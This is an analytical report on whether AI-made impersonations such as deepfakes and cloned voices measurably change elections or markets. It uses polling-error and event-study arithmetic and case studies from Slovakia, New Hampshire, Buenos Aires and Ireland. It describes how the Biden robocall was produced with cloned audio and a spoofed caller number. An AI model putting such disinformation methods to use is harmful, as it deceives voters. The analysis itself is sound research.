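# Forecasting when AI-enabled impersonation will measurably change elections or markets

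## What "measurably change" means for an election and for a market

AI-enabled impersonation is the use of artificial intelligence to pass off words, images or recordings as coming from a particular person or institution. Widely available software can copy a politician's voice from a short sample, put a candidate's face on another body, or produce a news photograph of an event that never happened. Since about 2018, researchers, officials and journalists have predicted that such material would swing elections and move financial markets. Judging those predictions, or making a new one, first requires deciding what counts as an effect and how large it must be to show up in votes or prices.

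### Deepfakes, cheapfakes and impersonation

A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that it appears to record something that did not happen. One example is the recording that circulated just before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The European Union's AI Act defines the term similarly, and the law firm Freshfields notes that its definition covers objects as well as people. The apparently AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon in 2023 is therefore a deepfake, although it shows nobody's face.

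A cheapfake is a misleading item made without AI, for example by cutting, slowing or mislabelling real footage. The term comes from Paris and Donovan's *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, which argues that successful deception has never required advanced technology. *Cheap fake*, an entry in an online reference work on media manipulation, cites an August 2020 video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, slowed down so that she seemed drunk.

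Impersonation is a false claim about who a message comes from. A fake text message sent in the name of a county election office with the wrong polling date is impersonation, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A cloned voice is both a deepfake and an impersonation.

The distinctions matter for forecasting because the effect of a fake is not the same as the effect of AI. If a campaign uses a voice-cloning tool but would otherwise have slowed down a real video, AI is responsible only for the difference between the effects of the two fakes. This substitution may be common. According to *Cheap fake*, NPR reported that deepfakes were mostly absent from the 2020 US presidential election because cheapfakes worked well enough.

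### Circulation, reach, persuasion and outcome

A headline about a deepfake "hitting" an election can mean any of four things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the fake circulated, that people saw it, that it changed what they believed or did, or that it changed the result.

A saved copy of a fake is enough to prove that it circulated. Its reach, the share of the relevant voters or traders who encountered it, is harder to establish. View counts include repeat viewers, automated accounts and people with no vote in the election, and they omit people who heard about the fake from a friend or a news bulletin. To show that a fake changed beliefs or behaviour, researchers must compare people who saw it with similar people who did not. Showing that it changed the result requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the fake.

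Deepfakes can circulate without reaching many people. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) documents synthetic images on several platforms during the campaign, but most of them reached only small audiences. On X, the accounts that posted the most deepfakes mostly had few followers, and accounts with large followings shared few deepfakes. People can also believe a fake without changing their behaviour. For example, a voter who already dislikes a candidate may fully believe a damaging fake and still vote as planned.

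### From exposure to votes

For an election, the steps from circulation to outcome form a chain of multiplications:

share of voters who switch = reach × share who believe × share of believers who switch

Suppose two candidates compete for one million voters, and a fake targeting one of them reaches 10% of the voters. If 30% of those 100,000 people believe it, and 5% of the 30,000 believers switch to the rival because of it, 1,500 people change their vote, or 0.15% of all voters. Each switch takes one vote from the target and gives one to the rival, so the margin moves by 3,000 votes, or 0.3 percentage points.

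These inputs are illustrative, and the last one assumes a larger effect than it appears to. The 5% applies to everyone who believes the fake, but only those who had intended to vote for the target can switch. If they make up half of the believers, one in ten of them has to switch. If mainly the target's opponents believe the fake, as one might expect, the required rate is higher still.

The sum also changes with what the 1,500 people do instead.

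| What the 1,500 voters do | Change in the margin (votes) | Change in the margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from the target to the rival | 3,000 | 0.30 |
| Switch from the target to a minor candidate | 1,500 | 0.15 |
| Stay home, all of them supporters of the target | 1,500 | about 0.15 |
| Stay home, half from each side | 0 | about 0 |

When a voter stays home, the targeted candidate loses one vote and the rival gains none, so the margin changes by half as much as when a voter switches sides. The last row applies to fakes about voting procedures. A false message about the polling date that reaches both camps equally lowers turnout but barely changes the margin, so the sender has to aim it at one side to shift the result.

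### Polling error and the minimum detectable effect

A 0.3-point shift is too small to detect by comparing the result with the final polls, which miss by much more than that in ordinary elections. In *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space*, Jennings and Wlezien averaged the polls from the last week before 220 national elections in 32 countries between 1942 and 2017. The mean absolute error for each party or candidate was 2.03 points overall, 2.7 in presidential elections and 1.8 in legislative ones. The fake in the example changes each candidate's share by an average of 0.15 points, about a thirteenth of the usual error.

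Polling errors on the margin are larger than errors on one candidate's share, because a vote switched between the two candidates changes the margin by two. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) examined 611 late polls and found an average error on the two-party margin of 3.3 points, compared with 5.3 in 2020 and 5.2 in 2016. National presidential polls missed by 2.6 points in 2024, close to their long-run average and almost nine times the 0.3 points in the example.

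The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that a given study design would usually find. With the conventional 5% significance test and a four-in-five chance of detection, it is about 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical random error of the estimate.

A researcher could commission one poll before the fake appears and another after it. Jennings and Wlezien give the standard error of a share *p* among *n* respondents as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1)). With 1,000 respondents and an even race, the standard error is 1.6 points for one candidate's share, 3.2 points for the lead, and 4.5 points for the change in the lead between two separate polls. The minimum detectable effect is about 12.5 points. Detecting a change of 0.3 points would require roughly 1.7 million respondents in each poll.

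A researcher might use the final national polls as the counterfactual and attribute the gap between them and the result to the fake. If the polls' errors, which average 2.6 points, follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 3.3 points and the minimum detectable effect is about 9 points. Finding no effect with this method would therefore rule out only effects of roughly 9 points or more.

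Larger samples would not help much, because sampling accounts for the smaller part of polling error. In the 16 countries for which Jennings and Wlezien had sample sizes, sampling alone would have produced an average error of 0.7 points, but the actual error was 1.8. The rest comes from mistakes that pollsters often share, such as wrong guesses about who will vote, and averaging polls does not remove a shared error.

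In the US midterms of November 2026, the Democrats' final lead in national House polls was about 9 points and their eventual lead was about 14, according to *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026). The 5-point gap is about seventeen times the effect in the example, and Morris attributes most of it to the models pollsters used to identify likely voters. Costas Panagopoulos, a political scientist interviewed before the vote for *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026), said that such a discrepancy could reflect either late developments or a fault in the polls. A researcher cannot tell which it was from the size of the gap, let alone pick out one fake among many late developments.

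Better designs do find small effects. Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018) studied television advertising in US presidential campaigns from 2004 to 2012 by comparing neighbouring counties that lay in different television markets and so received different numbers of advertisements. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French paper on fake news, summarises the result: seeing about 22 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other widened the gap in vote share by about half a percentage point. That is well within the error of any poll. Spenkuch and Toniatti could measure it because exposure differed between similar places for reasons that had little to do with local politics, and because they had data from several elections. Researchers seldom have either advantage when a fake spreads through national social networks in two days.

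### Decisive effects and measurable effects

An effect is decisive if it is large enough to change who won, whether or not anyone can detect it. In a very close race, a tiny number of votes can be decisive. Democrat Jake Johnson won Minnesota's 1st Congressional District in 2026 by 317 votes out of about 325,000, according to Inquisitr's *Jake Johnson defeats Brad Finstad, giving Democrats 260 House seats, AP projects* (2026). That margin is about 0.1 points, and he would have lost if 159 of his voters had switched to Finstad.

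With the reach and belief rates of the earlier example, 9,750 people in that district would have believed a fake, and fewer than 2% of them would have had to switch their votes to change the result. No poll could have detected that change. This is not evidence that a fake affected that race, but it shows that failing to detect an effect would not rule one out. In the most extreme case, a single vote decides the race. Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026) reports four such races in the New Hampshire House of Representatives in the same month. One switched vote would have reversed any of them, and one of the winner's voters staying home would have produced a tie.

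An effect can also be measurable without changing who wins. The half-point advertising effect is measurable, but it would not have changed the result of a contest with a five-point margin. Likewise, a randomised trial might show beyond reasonable doubt that a fake moved opinion by two points in a district that one party wins by thirty.

A forecaster therefore has to choose between two questions. The first is whether a deepfake will change who wins an election. This may already have happened, in some local race that nobody will ever identify. The second is whether researchers will measure a deepfake's effect on an election result, which depends as much on the available data and study designs as on how powerful the fakes are. Only the second question can have workable resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened.

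### Event studies of market prices

Financial economists have a standard tool for the equivalent problem in markets. An event study compares price changes in a short window around a piece of news with the changes expected without it. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, defines the central quantity, which in words is:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

The expected return is the counterfactual, which the analyst estimates from an earlier period, such as the 120 trading days before the event. The simplest method takes the security's average return over that period. The more common "market model" also accounts for how the security usually moves with the market. If a share normally moves one for one with the market and falls 3% on a day when the market falls 0.5%, its abnormal return is −2.5%. The market model doesn't help when a fake moves the entire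 market, because the market's return then includes the fake's effect, so the analyst has to use the average instead.

An abnormal return means little until the analyst compares it with normal variation over windows of the same length. For a share whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 2%, a one-day fall of 2.5% is unremarkable. Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, show that if returns are independent from one period to the next, the variance of the accumulated abnormal return grows in proportion to the length of the window, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of that length.

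The minimum detectable effect is proportional to the standard deviation, so minute-by-minute prices can reveal changes that are too small to detect in daily prices. For a share index with a daily standard deviation of 1%, the standard deviation over five minutes is about 1% divided by √78, or 0.11%, because the US trading day contains 78 five-minute windows. A sudden fall of 0.3% is less than a third of the daily standard deviation but more than two and a half times the five-minute one. The minimum detectable effect drops from 2.8% with daily prices to about 0.3% with five-minute prices.

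The counterfactual is also much easier to estimate for a market than for an election. Kothari and Warner put the expected return on a typical share at about 0.05% a day, which is practically zero over five minutes. An analyst can check that assumption against nearly 20,000 five-minute windows from one year of trading, preferably using those from the same time of day because prices move more near the open and the close. Jennings and Wlezien needed 75 years and 32 countries to collect 220 elections. An election also yields only one result, days or weeks after most people saw the fake, and the secret ballot prevents researchers from matching people's votes to whether they saw it. A 0.3% price move that lasts five minutes can therefore be detectable when a 5-point shift in a national vote is not.

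Much of this advantage disappears with coarser data. MacKinlay calculated that a study of 50 securities would detect a 1% abnormal return 94% of the time with daily prices, 35% with weekly prices and 12% with monthly prices. But a fake usually concerns one company on one occasion, and even daily prices give only an 8% chance of detecting a return of that size for a single security with a daily standard deviation of 2%. Effects on small, volatile companies are even harder to detect. Among US-listed firms from 1990 to 2002, Kothari and Warner found an average daily standard deviation of 1.4% in the least volatile tenth and 11.8% in the most volatile. With the same multiplier of 2.8, a one-day effect would have to be about 4% in the first group and 33% in the second before an analyst could expect to find it.

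An abnormal return also doesn't show what caused it. *Event Studies*, a chapter in an online guide to data analysis, lists the absence of other news in the window among the conditions for a causal reading, along with a correct model of expected returns. False reports often appear during a real crisis, when genuine news arrives every few minutes and prices are already swinging. A short window also helps detect an effect only if the effect falls inside it. If traders take hours to respond to a fake, the analyst has to widen the window, which lets in more ordinary variation and more unrelated news.

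## Fakes timed to the last days before a vote: Slovakia, New Hampshire, Buenos Aires and Ireland

Before the 2024 elections, specialists most feared a convincing fake released too late to answer. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that his nightmare was "some bombshell video or audio" around election day (WBHM, *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024*, 2024). Four fakes between 2023 and 2025 came close to this scenario. One smeared a party leader in Slovakia, one told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote, and two, in Buenos Aires and Ireland, announced that a candidate had withdrawn. No one appears to have directly measured the effect of any of them, but vote counts, polls and records of who received the fakes limit how large it could have been.

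### The Slovak recording and its audience

Slovakia elected its parliament on Saturday 30 September 2023. The main contenders were Smer, the party of the former prime minister Robert Fico, who promised to end military aid to Ukraine, and Progressive Slovakia, a pro-European liberal party led by Michal Šimečka. Slovak law forbids the media from discussing election developments in the last two days before a vote. On the Thursday, during this silence, a recording appeared of a conversation that never took place, in which Šimečka and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper Denník N, seemed to discuss rigging the election.

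*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) traces the clip hour by hour. The video showed a still picture of the two speakers, with subtitles to make up for the poor sound. At 12:05 Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwarded it from a hidden account to his public Telegram channel, where it got about 13,000 views. It reached a larger audience at around 3 p.m., when Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on two Facebook accounts. The police published a warning about AI fakes an hour later. Shortly before 10 p.m., the news agency AFP, which checks claims circulating on Slovak Facebook, reported that the conversation was not authentic. Facebook labelled the clip as false that day, but Marček's copy was still online in November.

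Robert Barca, the AFP fact-checker on the case, put the total at more than 100,000 views and mentioned another 30,000 from one Instagram post. An analyst at the Slovak company Gerulata Technologies gave a figure of "hundreds of thousands" of listeners to The Times, whose article *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (2023) does not explain the figure's source. The clip also spread by email and WhatsApp, where nobody can count the audience. Its maker remains unknown. Police halted their investigation in October 2024 because they could not trace the perpetrator, and a prosecutor then ordered them to reopen it, according to CEDMO's *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia*, an account by two Slovak fact-checkers.

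Even the crude view count is useful when compared with the margin. The Slovak State Election Commission's *Zápisnica o výsledku volieb do Národnej rady Slovenskej republiky* (2023), the official record of the result, gives Smer 681,017 votes and Progressive Slovakia 533,136, a gap of 147,881. Even if each of the 130,000 views came from a different Progressive Slovakia supporter who stayed at home because of the clip, the party would still have lost without it. Each viewer who switched to Smer instead would have widened the gap by two votes, so about 74,000 viewers, or 57%, would have had to switch to account for it. With an audience of 300,000, the required share is still about a quarter. The Times also reports that the clip spread particularly in Telegram channels that usually carried pro-Fico material, where few people can have been planning to vote for Šimečka.

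### Polls, exit polls and the Slovak result

Within days, people were claiming that the fake had decided the election, and they soon made the claim with more certainty. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) says without qualification in its subtitle that an altered video "swung" the vote. The usual argument is that Šimečka was ahead in the polls and then lost.

All five final polls preceded the recording. *Slovakia's Parliamentary Election*, a page from the polling aggregator PolitPro, dates them to 27 September, and Focus's own release for one of them, *Volebné preferencie politických strán* (2023), gives interview dates of 22 to 26 September. The two exit polls were conducted on election day. The Slovak Spectator reports that Focus approached 20,000 people as they left the polling station and that the Median agency surveyed 16,805. Median's percentages appear in Dunya News' *Progressive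 Slovakia leading in election, exit polls show*.

| | Smer (%) | Progressive Slovakia (%) | Smer's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKO, final poll | 17.7 | 18.0 | −0.3 |
| NMS, final poll | 19.4 | 19.7 | −0.3 |
| Median, final poll | 19.8 | 19.3 | +0.5 |
| Ipsos, final poll | 20.6 | 19.8 | +0.8 |
| FOCUS, final poll | 18.0 | 16.6 | +1.4 |
| Average of the five | 19.1 | 18.7 | +0.4 |
| Focus, exit poll | 21.9 | 23.5 | −1.6 |
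| Median, exit poll | 19.1 | 20.0 | −0.9 |
| Official result | 22.9 | 18.0 | +5.0 |

Smer led in three of the five final polls, so Šimečka had no clear lead to lose. Deloy (2023), in *Robert Fico's Direction-Social Democracy (Smer-SD) leads the general elections in Slovakia*, wrote at the time that Smer had won as the polls forecast, but by a larger margin than expected. If the fake had driven large numbers of voters away from Šimečka, his party, Progressive Slovakia, should have fallen well short of its polls. It finished 0.7 points below its polling average, well within the ordinary error for one party. Nearly all of the surprise came from Smer, which finished 3.8 points above its average.

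The exit polls count against the theory that the recording cost him a victory, although they are the reason many people believed it. Focus and Median questioned people who had just voted, two days after the recording spread. Anyone whom the clip had turned against Progressive Slovakia would have reported voting for another party or, having stayed at home, would not have been in the sample. The exit polls still put the party first. The gap of six or seven points between their margins and the official one is therefore a difference between how people voted and what the exit polls recorded, which a change of mind before voting cannot explain.

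Progressive Slovakia gained almost five points between the final polls and the Focus exit poll. By the reasoning of the theory's supporters, this would mean the recording helped the party, which is absurd. The sensible reading is that the exit polls were wrong. Their error removes the supposed evidence for a large effect, but polls that missed by this much cannot rule out a smaller one.

Slovak exit polls had misjudged Smer's vote before anyone was making deepfakes of Slovak politicians. In 2020 the same two agencies gave the party 13.9% and 14.9%, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Slovakian opposition party on course to win election* (2020), while PolitPro's figures imply that it received 18.3%. In 2010 exit polls missed Smer's result by six to seven points, which the political scientist Kevin Deegan-Krause called "quite shocking" in an interview with The Slovak Spectator (2010).

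The common explanation is that many Smer voters distrust pollsters and refuse to talk to them. Tomáš Valášek, vice-president of Progressive Slovakia, said this to The Times, and Dohnal (2023), in *Polls by Focus, Ako, NMS and Ipsos were relatively accurare*, gives the same explanation when summarising an analysis by the daily Sme. It fits the five pre-election polls, which all put Smer too low, but it fits the Focus exit poll less well. That poll had Smer only one point too low and Progressive Slovakia 5.5 points too high, whereas refusals by Smer voters alone would have inflated every other party's share by the same proportion.

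The choice of polling places may be part of the trouble. *Mobile Voters* (Gyárfášová, Hlatky and Slosiarik, 2024), which analyses the Focus data, reports that the agency interviewed people in 170 of about 6,000 districts, which it chose because they had matched the national result in earlier elections. But net movement between parties was larger in 2023 than in any other Slovak election, so those districts may no longer have mirrored the country.

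The fake recording about a rigged election could have contributed to the gap indirectly, by making some Smer voters even less willing to answer an exit poll. That would have changed the poll results without changing how anyone voted.

### Did the recording mobilise Fico's voters?

A different theory fits the figures better. Veronika Hincová Frankovská of the fact-checker Demagog SK suggested to The Times that the clips may have changed few minds but brought Progressive Slovakia's opponents out to vote. That would raise Smer's share and leave Šimečka's vote intact, which is roughly what happened. A later paper, *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, asserts that the fake played a key role in galvanising disenchanted voters, but describes its analysis as speculative and hypothetical for lack of data. It is the closest thing to a later estimate of the fake's effect, though it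 does not measure that effect.

The exit-poll data allow a rough check. According to Gyárfášová and colleagues, people who had not voted in 2020, excluding first-time voters, made up 8% of Smer's electorate in 2023, or about 54,000 people. Even if all of them turned out because of the recording, Smer would have won by more than 90,000 votes without them. The check misses anyone who voted in 2020 and would otherwise have skipped 2023, and it relies on an exit poll with known faults. But it covers the group that the mobilisation theory is mostly about, and that group was too small to change the winner. Gyárfášová and colleagues attribute these voters' return to frustration with a chaotic government, Smer's radical turn and the novelty of Hlas, a more moderate party that had split from Smer.

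Late deciders alone can't explain the surprise either. In the FOCUS poll, 3.2% of respondents planned to vote but had not chosen a party. Even if all of them had picked Smer, its share in that poll would have risen from 18.0% to about 21.4%, still below its election result.

A much smaller effect could still have decided who governed, because the party that came first needed coalition partners. Fico formed a coalition with Hlas and the Slovak National Party (SNS) that held 79 of the 150 seats. SNS had cleared the 5% threshold for entering parliament by fewer than 20,000 votes. Without it, Smer and Hlas would have held about 73 seats and lacked a majority. The recording's known audience was large enough to include 20,000 nationalist voters who could have been swayed. But SNS received 5.6% of the vote, close to its 5.7% average in the final polls, so there is no sign of a late surge. An effect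 of this size could fall within the polling error, and no one has found evidence of it.

De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, an essay in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, call it reductive to say that deepfakes swung the election. They point to years of pro-Russian messaging, widespread fatigue with the war in Ukraine and a collapse of trust. Before the election, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half believed stories about election manipulation. People who already expected a rigged vote could learn little from a fake about one. But De Nadal and Jančárik also argue that studies finding a small audience for misinformation can miss what circulates in private messages, and that politicians such as Harabin and Marček, by passing off a fake as genuine, make it more credible than it would be alone. Both points are good reasons to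 distrust the view count, but they don't show that the recording swung the election.

Valášek's opinion carries some weight too, because his party lost and had reason to blame the forgery. He told The Times that his party's analysis showed it doing better among undecided voters in the last days, and that the fake "just hasn't had that effect".

### The New Hampshire robocall

The New Hampshire case is better documented because the fake went to a list of telephone numbers. On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before the state's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of people received a recorded call that used a copy of President Joe Biden's voice. The recording complained about "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's, and asked Democrats to save their votes for the general election. It told them, "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." This was false, since voting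 in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November.

*Forfeiture Order* (2024), from the US telephone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), describes how the call was made. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and sent it on the Saturday morning to an acquaintance, a street magician, who returned two recorded versions in little over an hour using software from the company ElevenLabs. The recording cost $150, excluding the cost of placing the calls. Kramer had the calls display the number of a prominent New Hampshire Democrat who was running a campaign to get voters to write in Biden's name, since Biden had not put it on the ballot.

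The reported number of calls varies by source. The company whose equipment placed them reported 9,581, the last at 7:12 p.m. Kramer told investigators that he had sent the message to 5,000 people, but he had ordered "probably 25k" calls. An FCC lawyer quoted by CyberScoop based the fine on 3,000 calls. The figure of 9,581 is the best of these because it comes from the operator's records, but it counts calls started. Some will have rung out or reached an answering machine or someone who hung up.

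Biden won with more than 79,000 write-in votes, according to NHPR's *How write-in votes broke down in the 2024 NH primary* (2024). Citizens Count's *2024 NH Presidential Primary* gives him 64% and his nearest rival, Congressman Dean Phillips, 20%. Together these figures imply a margin of about 54,000 votes.

Assuming that each call reached a different person who would otherwise have voted for Biden gives an upper bound on the damage, which then depends only on how many of those people obeyed.

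| Share of calls that cost Biden a vote | 5,000 calls | 9,581 calls | 25,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 96 | 250 |
| 5% | 250 | 479 | 1,250 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 1,916 | 5,000 |
| 100% | 5,000 | 9,581 | 25,000 |

Even the impossible case in the bottom right corner, with the most calls and complete obedience, removes less than half of Biden's margin. The calculation leaves out couples who listened to one message together and people who heard the message second-hand, but doubling every figure would not change the winner.

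Field experiments suggest that even the top row overstates the effect. Green and Gerber's *Get Out the Vote*, a handbook that pools many randomised trials of campaign methods, puts the average effect of a prerecorded call on turnout at a small fraction of a percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. *Do Robotic Calls From Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?* (Shaw, Green and colleagues, 2012) reports the closest parallel, a trial in which the governor of Texas recorded a genuine message to voters in his own party's primary. The trial found no clear effect on turnout or vote choice. If Kramer's call had lowered turnout by 0.2 points among the people called, Biden would have lost 19 votes. However, these experiments tested honest appeals. A false claim that voting now is pointless or against the voter's interests might work better than a reminder to vote, so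 a compliance rate of a few percent is conceivable.

A researcher could have measured the effect more directly by matching Kramer's list of numbers, which survived as evidence, to official US records of who voted (though not for whom). Comparing the people called with an equally large group of similar Democrats would give a minimum detectable effect of about 2 points, or roughly 190 lost votes, if half of each group usually votes. No poll could detect an effect that small. The comparison would be imperfect because Kramer did not choose his targets at random. The file was labelled as a list of Democrats who had voted in the 2020 primary. No published study appears to have attempted this. The American Prospect (2026) writes that the robocall had "limited impact", which is probably right but is not based on a measurement.

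### Fine and acquittal

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It set a base of $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls, then doubled the total because it considered the conduct egregious. The offence was displaying a false caller number with intent to defraud and cause harm, which would have been illegal whether or not the voice was AI-generated. In February 2024 the commission had separately confirmed that existing limits on "artificial or prerecorded" voices in phone calls also cover AI-generated voices. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, settled for $1 million.

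New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer on 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of all 22 counts on 13 June 2025, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer had admitted organising the calls and testified that he wanted to warn the public about AI. He had earlier worked for Phillips, whose campaign denied any involvement.

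Kramer argued that the primary was a straw poll outside the voter suppression law because the national party had not sanctioned it, according to Ramer (2025), *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. On the other charges, he argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate. He told the Associated Press that he would not pay the federal fine.

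The regulator and the jury reached opposite conclusions about the same phone calls, and neither proceeding needed to establish that anyone had stayed at home. A forecaster who writes resolution criteria around fines or convictions is therefore predicting what regulators and juries will do.

### False withdrawals in Buenos Aires and Ireland

The two fakes of 2025 made a simpler claim, that a candidate was no longer running. To work, such a fake only has to persuade supporters that a vote for her would be wasted, even if their opinion of her stays the same.

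Buenos Aires elected half of its city legislature on Sunday 18 May 2025. The night before, after campaigning had ended, a video spread on X in which former president Mauricio Macri seemed to announce that his party, PRO, was withdrawing its leading candidate, Silvia Lospennato. He appeared to ask her supporters to vote for Manuel Adorni, President Javier Milei's spokesman. Macri and Lospennato denounced the video as a fake, and the city's electoral court ordered X to remove the posts. Adorni won with 30.1%, ahead of the centre-left candidate Leandro Santoro with 27.4% and Lospennato with 15.9%. View counts on X are a poor measure of how many of the city's voters saw the video.

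Even without the fake, Lospennato could not plausibly have won. She would have needed 11.5 more points, or well over a third of Adorni's voters, just to draw level with Santoro. Adorni beat Santoro by 2.8 points, so the video would have decided who came first if it had moved 2.8% of the electorate from Lospennato to Adorni, or about 15% of the people who would otherwise have chosen her. That is a large shift for a disputed video to cause in one night, but it is less implausible than the figures for Slovakia, and the result alone does not rule it out. Because the legislature's seats are allocated in proportion to votes, a shift of that size would have affected the parties' prestige more than their power.

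In Ireland the fake appeared on 21 October 2025, three days before the presidential election. It imitated a news bulletin by the public broadcaster RTÉ, including its journalists, and showed the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was leaving the race. Connolly publicly rejected the video, and Facebook's owner, Meta, removed it within hours. The Irish press reported close to 30,000 views. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detectors of fake political video, mentions the video alongside a similar clip announcing the resignation of Moldova's president.

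Connolly won with 63.4% of the valid vote, about 489,000 votes ahead of Heather Humphreys. If every view had lost her a vote, her lead would have shrunk by about 6%. Another candidate, Jim Gavin of the governing party Fianna Fáil, really did withdraw, on 5 October, too late to take his name off the ballot. Every outlet carried the news for nearly three weeks, yet more than 100,000 people still voted for him. Some were no doubt protesting against the choice of candidates. Even so, announcing a withdrawal evidently does not eliminate a candidate's vote, and Connolly's supporters also had her own denial.

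### What late timing changes

A late release gives the target less time to reply, but in these cases the replies were still fast. AFP published its check ten hours after Harabin's post, and the White House confirmed that the Biden call was fake the day after it went out, before the polls opened. It is not known how many of the people who encountered the fakes also encountered the corrections. Slovakia's silence rules made it harder for the correction to reach people because they largely kept broadcasters and newspapers from covering the story, but they also stopped those outlets from repeating the accusation to a national audience.

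A fake released this late also has less time to spread. If each of the Slovak clip's 130,000 views had come from a different voter, it would have reached 3% of the electorate. By then, many voters can no longer be persuaded, and some have already mailed their ballots.

On the other hand, a late fake is fresher in voters' minds when they vote. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) found in a Texas experiment that television advertising moved voters noticeably, but that most of the effect faded within about a week. If fakes behave similarly, one seen on the eve of the vote has more effect on polling day than one seen a month earlier. Timing matters most for fakes about what to do on the day, such as the robocall and the false withdrawals. A voter tricked into staying at home cannot correct the mistake after the polls close, whereas one who believes a slander months earlier has time to learn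 that it is false.

Late timing also makes a fake's effect harder to measure. Pollsters don't have time to measure opinion again before the vote, so any large polling miss can look like the fake's effect, as it did in Slovakia. Of these four fakes, only the New Hampshire robocall left a record of who was exposed and who was not.

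## Counting the fakes in the elections of 2024 and 2025

Famous cases such as the Slovak recording and the New Hampshire robocall are a poor guide to how common such fakes are. Several research groups, an educational charity and one large platform have tried to count them. Nearly all found less AI-made material than people had feared, but a low total means little unless we know what the counting method could have detected.

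### Lists of known cases

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute published a series of reports on the elections of 2024. Its researchers worked from open sources, and in the UK campaign they monitored published material about the use of AI, as Stockwell told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 (*Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*). Their first report found AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed. For June and July 2024, they identified 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections*.

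This count includes only fakes that spread widely and that someone established were made with AI. It therefore leaves out fakes that stayed in a few private groups and fakes that fooled everybody.

Most of the viral cases in the UK came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking or trolling, according to The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024), an article based on the centre's analysis. Conventional bot accounts, which flood posts with fake comments, played a larger part than generative AI. One Russian-linked operation, CopyCop, used chatbots to rewrite real news stories with a slant. Many of its articles still contained the operators' instructions to the chatbot, and the articles attracted little engagement. This suggests the operation failed, although careless operators are also the easiest to catch.

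The centre's study of the US election found AI-generated material attacking candidates, bot farms posing as American voters, and invented celebrity endorsements. *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025) reports a lack of evidence that any of this measurably affected the result. It also asks governments to make platforms share data on disinformation campaigns, because researchers need the data to assess attempts to target voters. Without it, researchers could not have measured an impact of ordinary size.

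For 2025, *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes AI-enabled financial scams, attempts to lower turnout, and more sophisticated disinformation that is harder to debunk. If fakes are becoming harder to debunk, a list of confirmed cases will miss more of them each year, so the confirmed total could stay flat while the actual number rises.

WIRED magazine kept a worldwide list of known uses of AI in the 2024 elections. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, classifies every entry by whether its maker meant to deceive. They found no such intent in 39 cases. Four of the other 39 were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception in a year when about two billion people voted.

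Despite the title, some items on the list are not deepfakes. They include chatbots that gave voters wrong answers, AI presenters that Venezuelan journalists used to avoid reprisals, and a video that turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI. For each of the deceptive items, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that someone could have made a similar fake without AI for a few hundred dollars at most.

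They acknowledge that 78 is a surprisingly small number, and that either fakes were rare or the list has many gaps. A rival list by the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, has 133 entries, although it starts in September 2023. Ecologists who want to know how many animals they have missed compare two separate samples, and the same method would work here:

estimated total = (entries on list A × entries on list B) ÷ entries on both

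The estimated total would be about 150 cases if the two lists shared 70 entries, and about 260 if they shared 40. The method assumes that appearing on one list makes a case no more likely to appear on the other. That assumption fails because both lists draw on publicly known cases, so the true total would be higher than the estimate. Comparing such lists cannot reveal fakes that never became publicly known.

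### AI's share of false claims

A count of fakes also needs to be compared with the total number of viral falsehoods. Sixteen viral fakes in the UK campaign would be a large share of twenty viral falsehoods but a very small share of two thousand.

The News Literacy Project, a US educational charity, compiled every viral falsehood about the 2024 presidential election that its staff could find, partly by following the work of established fact-checkers (*Misinformation Dashboard*, 2024). The final tally, reported in *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*, was 941 items, of which 6%, or about 56, involved AI. The most common tactic, asserting something false without offering any evidence, accounted for 147.

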